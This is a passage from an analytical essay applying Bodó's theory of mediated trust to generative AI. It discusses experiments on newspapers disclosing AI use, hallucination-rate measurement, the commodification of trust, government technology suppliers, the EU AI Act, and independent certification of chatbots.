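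Bodó's theory may explain the lack of a clear difference in trust. Both groups saw pages that looked like Google's, so the mediator was the same even though the supposed author differed. People who trusted Google therefore had little reason to rate the pages differently.

### Newspapers that disclose their use of AI

The newspaper in the example might also use AI to prepare its story. In 2021 Bodó predicted that people would lose confidence in institutions that hand their decisions to opaque systems. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) tested the related question of whether readers trust news less when journalists disclose that they used AI. They ran a conjoint experiment with 683 participants, a method in which researchers vary several features of an item at random to estimate how much each one affects people's judgements.

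Disclosure lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the news for every task the researchers tested, though by different amounts. The effect also varied with readers' political position and knowledge of AI in journalism, among other factors, and the preprint of April 2025 also lists their attitudes to AI. Mattis and colleagues identified five types of reader with distinct preferences, so an average effect may describe few readers well.

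*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which detailed disclosures led to lower trust scores and fewer subscriptions, while a one-line notice produced results similar to no disclosure. This conflicts with the Amsterdam finding that every disclosure did harm. The two experiments measured trust differently, which may explain the conflict, but the effect of a short notice remains uncertain.

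Bodó's prediction holds up fairly well here, although he did not say that confidence falls only when people learn about the AI. A newspaper that does not disclose its use of AI avoids the loss until somebody finds out, which gives editors a reason to tell readers less. His prediction was also about institutions that let machines decide, and an editor who uses AI to tidy a paragraph still decides what to print.

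Lower trust can be an improvement, though. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports that readers who learned that AI had played a large part in an article often checked its sources more. That caution is appropriate if AI makes the article less reliable, but readers may be trusting the newspaper less for no good reason if an editor has checked every sentence.

The British survey found that people trust chatbots more than newspapers. This and the earlier finding can both be true if people expect different things from chatbots and newspapers. A reader may accept an AI-generated summary from a chatbot but still feel cheated when she finds one under a reporter's name.

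### Measuring nonsense

Neither the survey nor the experiments measure how often chatbots are wrong. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, has measured part of this. Its AA-Omniscience test shows how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = questions answered wrongly ÷ all questions not answered correctly

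In the autumn of 2026, Artificial Analysis found that some leading models guessed far less often than others, so "nonsense" is not a fair description of AI in general.

A model with a high rate can still give mostly correct answers, because the rate is calculated only from the questions it fails to answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gets three wrong and leaves two unanswered. Its rate is 60 per cent, because it gave wrong answers to three of the five questions it didn't get right, but only about 3 per cent of all its answers are wrong. A second model answers 40 questions correctly, gets three wrong and leaves 57 unanswered. Its rate is 5 per cent, but about 7 per cent of its answers are wrong. The second model is better at leaving a question unanswered when it would otherwise get it wrong, but an answer from the first is more likely to be right.

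The other reading of "nonsense", as errors that readers cannot distinguish from correct information, is more defensible. A low error rate makes such errors rarer but does not help readers identify them. The woman with heartburn could use the published figures to choose a chatbot, but not to determine whether its answer about her kidneys was a guess.

The measurements also weaken the conclusion of *Mediated trust*, where Bodó held that it is at best impossible to establish whether mediators are trustworthy. Chatbots are easier to examine than the platforms he discussed. An outsider can hardly book 3,000 flats to find out how often Airbnb hosts disappoint guests, but a testing firm can put thousands of questions to a chatbot and compare the answers with known facts, without needing the company's records. Bodó rightly saw that developers' frequent changes to their models are a problem for anyone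 relying on past experience, but the test can be repeated for each new version.

Such a test still has a narrow scope. It covers questions with settled answers, whereas the woman is asking about a new study that specialists may still dispute. Her app may also use a different setting from the tested one, or search the web before it answers. The test measures only part of what Bodó calls ability, and it does not cover benevolence. A chatbot that never guessed could still favour an advertiser's medicine or pass on what she said about her health. Testers could look for favouritism by asking about advertised and unadvertised medicines, but they would find only the kinds they thought to look for. They could not learn what happens to her data from the answers.

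Anyone who relies on the scores must also trust the firm that publishes them. This is less of a problem for Bodó's theory than it may seem, because auditors have the same role in his account of how institutions earn trust, and other firms can repeat a test and dispute the result. But even a perfect test would not answer the question about risk that Bodó, Weigl and Araujo raise. If the woman stops taking her medicine because of a wrong answer, the error rate is irrelevant to whether the company owes her anything.

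## What Bodó proposes for governing trust mediators, 2021–2026

Since 2021, Bodó has published law and policy proposals on what trust mediators owe the people who rely on them. Most of these proposals state an aim but leave others to work out the rules that would achieve it.

### Trust for sale

In May 2021 Bodó published a working paper, *The commodification of trust*, and a month later a shorter version on the London School of Economics' business blog. Both begin with how societies produced trust before the internet. Families, congregations and professional associations produce it for their own members. Schools, courts and the press produce it as a public good. Lawyers, accountants, insurers, banks and the Mafia sell it, and digital mediators are the newest sellers. In the blog post, Bodó writes that people turn to all the older sources for familiarity, control and "insurance", by which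 he means any way of limiting the harm if trust is misplaced.

People have paid notaries for centuries, so selling trust cannot be harmful in itself. But in the working paper, Bodó argues that digital mediators often produce trust far from where people need it, which detaches it from local relationships and customs. He also argues that once people need good standing with a private company to work or trade, they must labour continuously to keep it or face "devastating exclusion". The blog post mentions platform workers who lost their accounts and scores, and Donald Trump, whom the large social networks had banned that January.

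Similarly, if Airbnb closes the account of a host with ten years of good reviews, guests who would have booked with her the day before no longer have those reviews to rely on. By contrast, an innkeeper who quarrelled with her bank would have kept her good reputation among her neighbours.

Bodó argues that turning trust into a commodity may have a "catastrophic impact" on the foundations of society. He takes this argument from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who in 1944 called land, labour and money "fictitious commodities" because markets treat them as if they were produced for sale. Labour, for example, is part of a person's life, and a market that treats it purely as merchandise can ruin the person.

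The analogy is suggestive, but it fits some mediators better than others. Airbnb mostly creates relationships between people who would otherwise never have met. The worry is more convincing when a mediator enters an existing relationship, as when parents on one street consult an app about babysitters instead of asking each other. Polanyi also described how societies defended themselves with factory laws and trade unions, without abolishing wages. Similar protections for an Airbnb host might include the right to appeal against exclusion and to take her reviews to a competitor.

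Chatbot users have no reputation score to lose, so with generative AI, exclusion is more likely to affect the people and businesses that chatbots describe. A restaurant that a chatbot never recommends, or wrongly reports as closed, has no profile page where it can reply. This case follows from Bodó's argument, though he did not discuss it in 2021.

### Improve them or stop using them

Bodó ends the blog post by calling for technological mediators to be made more trustworthy, or abandoned if that is impossible. He also wants societies to preserve and increase trust in public institutions. He thinks the most important task is to keep commodified trust from endangering the relationships it enters.

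The demand to improve mediators or abandon them is hard to reconcile with *Mediated trust*, where Bodó concluded that, at best, their trustworthiness cannot be established. If nobody can tell whether a reform has worked, the demand would require people to abandon every mediator, including good ones. It makes more sense if it puts the burden of proof on companies to show that their systems deserve trust before others adopt them.

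Even then, the right decision depends on the alternative. Suppose a welfare office uses software that wrongly accuses 3 in 100 honest claimants of fraud, and its officials used to accuse 5 in 100. Abandoning the software would mean two more false accusations for every 100 honest claimants. That could still be right if claimants can get an official's mistake corrected within a week but need a year to overturn the software's. The office therefore has to compare both the number of mistakes and how easily people can undo them.

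Bodó says that individuals find many of these systems hard to avoid. A ministry that buys software has more choice, because it can set conditions before it signs a contract.

### Governments and their suppliers

Bodó and the legal scholar Heleen Janssen discussed such buyers in a working paper, *Here Be Dragons* (2021), and a journal article, *Maintaining trust in a technologized public sector* (2022). They point out that private companies design, train and maintain most of the technical components that public services use, but citizens judge the service as a whole. If the government's system for detecting welfare fraud fails, people lose confidence in the government, whoever wrote the software.

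*Here Be Dragons* describes trust in government as a valuable asset under attack from many sides. Governments adopt technology partly to protect that trust, because automated decisions are expected to be cheap, impartial and consistent. But a technical component of doubtful quality makes the government vulnerable in new ways. The argument covers much more than AI, and the later article also discusses the distance-learning systems that schools hastily adopted during the pandemic and plans to put land registries, educational credentials and central bank money on blockchains.

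If a supplier's software fails, the supplier may lose only a contract, while the government may lose some of the goodwill it needs to collect taxes or run a vaccination campaign. Bodó, Weigl and Araujo later wrote about mediators that shift risk to other people. A public body accepts this kind of risk when it signs a contract with the supplier.

Bodó and Janssen propose several policy options for protecting trust in government even if some of its technology proves "fundamentally untrustworthy". This is more realistic than abandoning every doubtful system, since it allows for bad components that get through. But the aim is ambiguous, because a ministry could protect trust for a while by concealing failures or blaming the supplier. Bodó's later remarks on the Dutch benefits scandal suggest he would reject both tactics, since he held responsible the officials who failed to stop the algorithm.

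A British case that Bodó mentions in the 2021 blog post suggests that institutions should keep a human alternative to the automated systems they adopt. In August 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades for pupils whose exams the government had cancelled. Bodó calls the system a "grading AI", although it was a conventional statistical formula. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Four days after the results came out, the government dropped the algorithm and accepted the teachers' grades. It could do so that quickly because the teachers had already done their assessments. A benefits office that dismissed its advisers and used a chatbot instead would have no comparable alternative.

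### When people distrust the regulator

In seminar slides from October 2024, Bodó and colleagues write that regulation is not the only source of trustworthy technology, "especially if regulator is untrusted or untrustworthy". They also want to build institutions for "strategically managed distrust". Five researchers presented the slides, so neither point is Bodó's alone, but the second closely follows his earlier account of how auditors and courts make institutions trustworthy.

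The first point conflates two problems that need different remedies. If a competent regulator makes Airbnb remove fake reviews, travellers are better protected even if they think the regulator is useless, though some may avoid a service that now deserves their trust. If the regulator is corrupt but travellers trust it, its approval encourages them to rely on reviews that nobody has checked. In the first case people need assurance from someone they believe, while in the second they need protection from someone else. Bodó's survey of Facebook users, in which regulation hardly affected trust, is evidence only about how people regard regulators.

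Companies are one possible source of protection. Most large platforms have "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harmful content and behaviour. According to the slides, Weigl and Bodó were studying how these teams define their tasks, set priorities and handle competing pressures. These teams know the system far better than outsiders do, but their employer can overrule them or cut their budget.

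Managed distrust would assign fault-finding to someone with less to lose if faults are found. For example, a health ministry that adopts a chatbot could pay a doctors' association to look for dangerous answers and publish what it finds, and require the supplier to respond within a week. Patients would benefit from the doctors' professional pride.

Bodó and Weigl (2025), in *The Frameworks of Trust and Trustlessness Around Algorithmic Control Technologies*, explain why they do not want technology to take over this work entirely. The chapter is mainly about blockchains, which enthusiasts call "trustless" because the software supposedly lets strangers deal with each other without trusting anybody. Bodó and Weigl reply that institutions produce trust while doing other things. Schools teach reading, but they also bring together children from different backgrounds and give them shared knowledge.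 Public broadcasters provide a common baseline for people who disagree.

In the chapter, Bodó and Weigl criticise a 2018 study which estimated that about a third of employment in the United States goes into upholding trust, and which proposed using blockchains to save some of this cost. They argue that the calculation leaves out what the work does besides reducing risk. Fast food may be more efficient than cooking for friends, they write, but it is obvious what it lacks. The comparison does not fit all such work. Hardly anyone values checking invoices for fraud for the company it provides, and hospital staff could spend more time with patients if these checks were automated.

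Bodó and Weigl also quote a strategy paper in which the city of Amsterdam says that governments since the 1980s have tried to run themselves like businesses and have come to regard citizens as self-interested people who need checking. They warn that trust collapses when a public body relies on control instead of trust. This warning can be reconciled with the call for managed distrust if the scrutiny is directed at those who hold power, such as ministries and technology companies, and not at people who apply for benefits.

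### Legal power and technological power

Bodó's inaugural lecture of 23 April 2026, *The governance of technology, the government of the self and of others*, treats law as one of the powers that need attention. Its abstract calls law "an instrument of power" that has traditionally restrained and directed technology. Legal power now competes with technological power, which is rapidly becoming more concentrated, and neither is fully prepared for the disruption. The title echoes lectures that the philosopher Michel Foucault gave in 1982–83. Foucault used "government" to mean any way of directing people's conduct, including one's own. In this sense, a ranking or a default setting governs people even though it is not a law.

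According to *The governance of technology, the government of others* (2026), the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the lecture, the risks of digital infrastructure now lie in everything the technology touches, rather than in the technology itself. Those who govern it therefore have to deal with "human lives and shared worlds" as well as machines. They must also ensure that systems reflect local values and history, even when no single state controls those systems. In 2021 Bodó objected that a worldwide company cannot share everyone's values. The lecture's starting point implies that local communities should have some say in how such a company's systems work among them, whatever the company's values.

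Treating law and technology as competing powers is useful but can mislead, because technology companies are among the main users of the law, which they need to enforce their contracts and protect their software. Books3, a collection of pirated books, shows a limit of legal power more clearly, because copies remained after it was taken down. The law could still be enforced against a known company that trained a model on one of those copies, but enforcing it against thousands of anonymous users would have been harder.

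The University of Amsterdam also writes that the power of the legal profession is "next in line to be disrupted", and that the lecture asks how lawyers can prepare. The university does not name AI as the cause, but chatbots that draft contracts and answer legal questions are an obvious candidate. Most respondents in the British survey by Enock and Margetts already trusted them on such matters. If people turn to chatbots instead of lawyers, the profession that is supposed to restrain the companies will also compete with them for clients. Lawyers' warnings about AI may then sound self-interested even when they are right.

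As for remedies, the announcement presents them as an open problem, namely what kinds of knowledge and what instruments the task requires.

### The AI Act

The European Union already has one such instrument, the AI Act. It bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for others, which resembles what Bodó demanded in 2021, though the comparison is not his. One banned use is social scoring, and Bodó had mentioned the Chinese social credit system as an example of what many people fear. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document how the models work and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it and reduce the dangers.

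Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

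These powers partly make up for the lack of outside scrutiny that Bodó criticised in 2021. An evaluation shows how a model responds to tests, but evaluators would need the company's usage records to find out what millions of people have asked and which answers they believed.

The Act does less to organise distrust. For most systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, the provider assesses its own compliance, but Bodó's theory requires a second party with a reason to object. The woman who stopped taking her heartburn medicine would have to seek compensation under other laws. A chatbot could also meet all of the Act's requirements while drawing readers away from the newspapers that check its claims. Bodó considers this kind of damage the most important problem, and a law that regulates one system at a time is badly suited to preventing it.

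### Repairing institutions first

McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, also consider technical and legal requirements for the AI industry too narrow. They argue that policymakers should not treat generative AI simply as a product, because it can imitate human communication and adds to what a society collectively knows. Drawing on actor-network theory, which studies how people and things together produce outcomes, they argue that trust in a chatbot arises from a wide network that includes politicians, news organisations, universities and government bodies, many of which have no part in building it. They conclude that policymakers must first combat the "post-truth political crisis" and restore public trust in democratic institutions.

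Bodó agrees with much of this. He also places technology within a wider set of institutions, and in 2021 he called for more trust in public ones. But he and Janssen were concerned with the opposite effect, in which failing technology leads people to distrust government. Both effects can occur at once, and then it is poor advice to restore trust in government first. A government that waited for citizens to trust it again before acting on a faulty welfare system would keep giving them reasons to distrust it.

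They also disagree about what policy should achieve. McIntyre and colleagues see low public trust in AI as a challenge to overcome, and trustworthy AI partly as a way to overcome it. Bodó considers more trust an improvement only if the system deserves it.

The evidence on how trust in AI relates to trust in institutions is mixed. Bodó's survey gives McIntyre and colleagues some support, because people who were generally trusting also tended to trust Facebook. If chatbots follow the same pattern, the two will rise and fall together. In the British survey, however, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, which suggests that some may use chatbots in place of sources they distrust. Restoring trust in journalism might then reduce reliance on chatbots. Only repeated interviews with the same people could show which pattern is stronger.

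### Who could certify a mediator?

Government certification of a chatbot will not reassure someone who distrusts both the companies and the government. A private certifier may do no better. Bodó and Weigl point out that credit rating agencies helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis by putting short-term profit above their duty to produce trust, even though the industry was heavily regulated. The agencies were also paid by the banks whose products they rated, and an AI auditor that depends on developers for its fees would have the same reason to be lenient.

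Bodó's account of organised distrust suggests using several certifiers with different loyalties, so that nobody has to trust any one of them completely. A consumer association, a university laboratory and a public agency could each test the same chatbot and gain credit for exposing what the others missed. Suppose each of them overlooks one serious flaw in five. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three overlook the same flaw is

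0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1 per cent. But if all three rely on the same file supplied by the developer, and the file leaves out the flaw, they will all miss it. The number of certifiers then makes no difference.

Independent checks therefore require access that doesn't depend on the developer's permission, since developers have little reason to grant it to their harshest critics. Even a state that people distrust can help, because it can compel a company to open its systems and then leave the judgement to others. The Commission's power to appoint outside experts is a step in this direction, although the Commission chooses them. People who distrust the Commission might accept the findings more readily if consumer groups or national parliaments chose some of the experts.

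Rival certifiers could also deepen the divisions that worry Bodó. In the 2021 blog post, he warned that people who lose trust in government may fall back on "communal and tribal" networks. Each political camp might have its own certifier that approves its favourite chatbot. Certifiers could limit this by publishing their questions and the chatbot's answers with their verdicts, so that the camps could at least argue about the same results.
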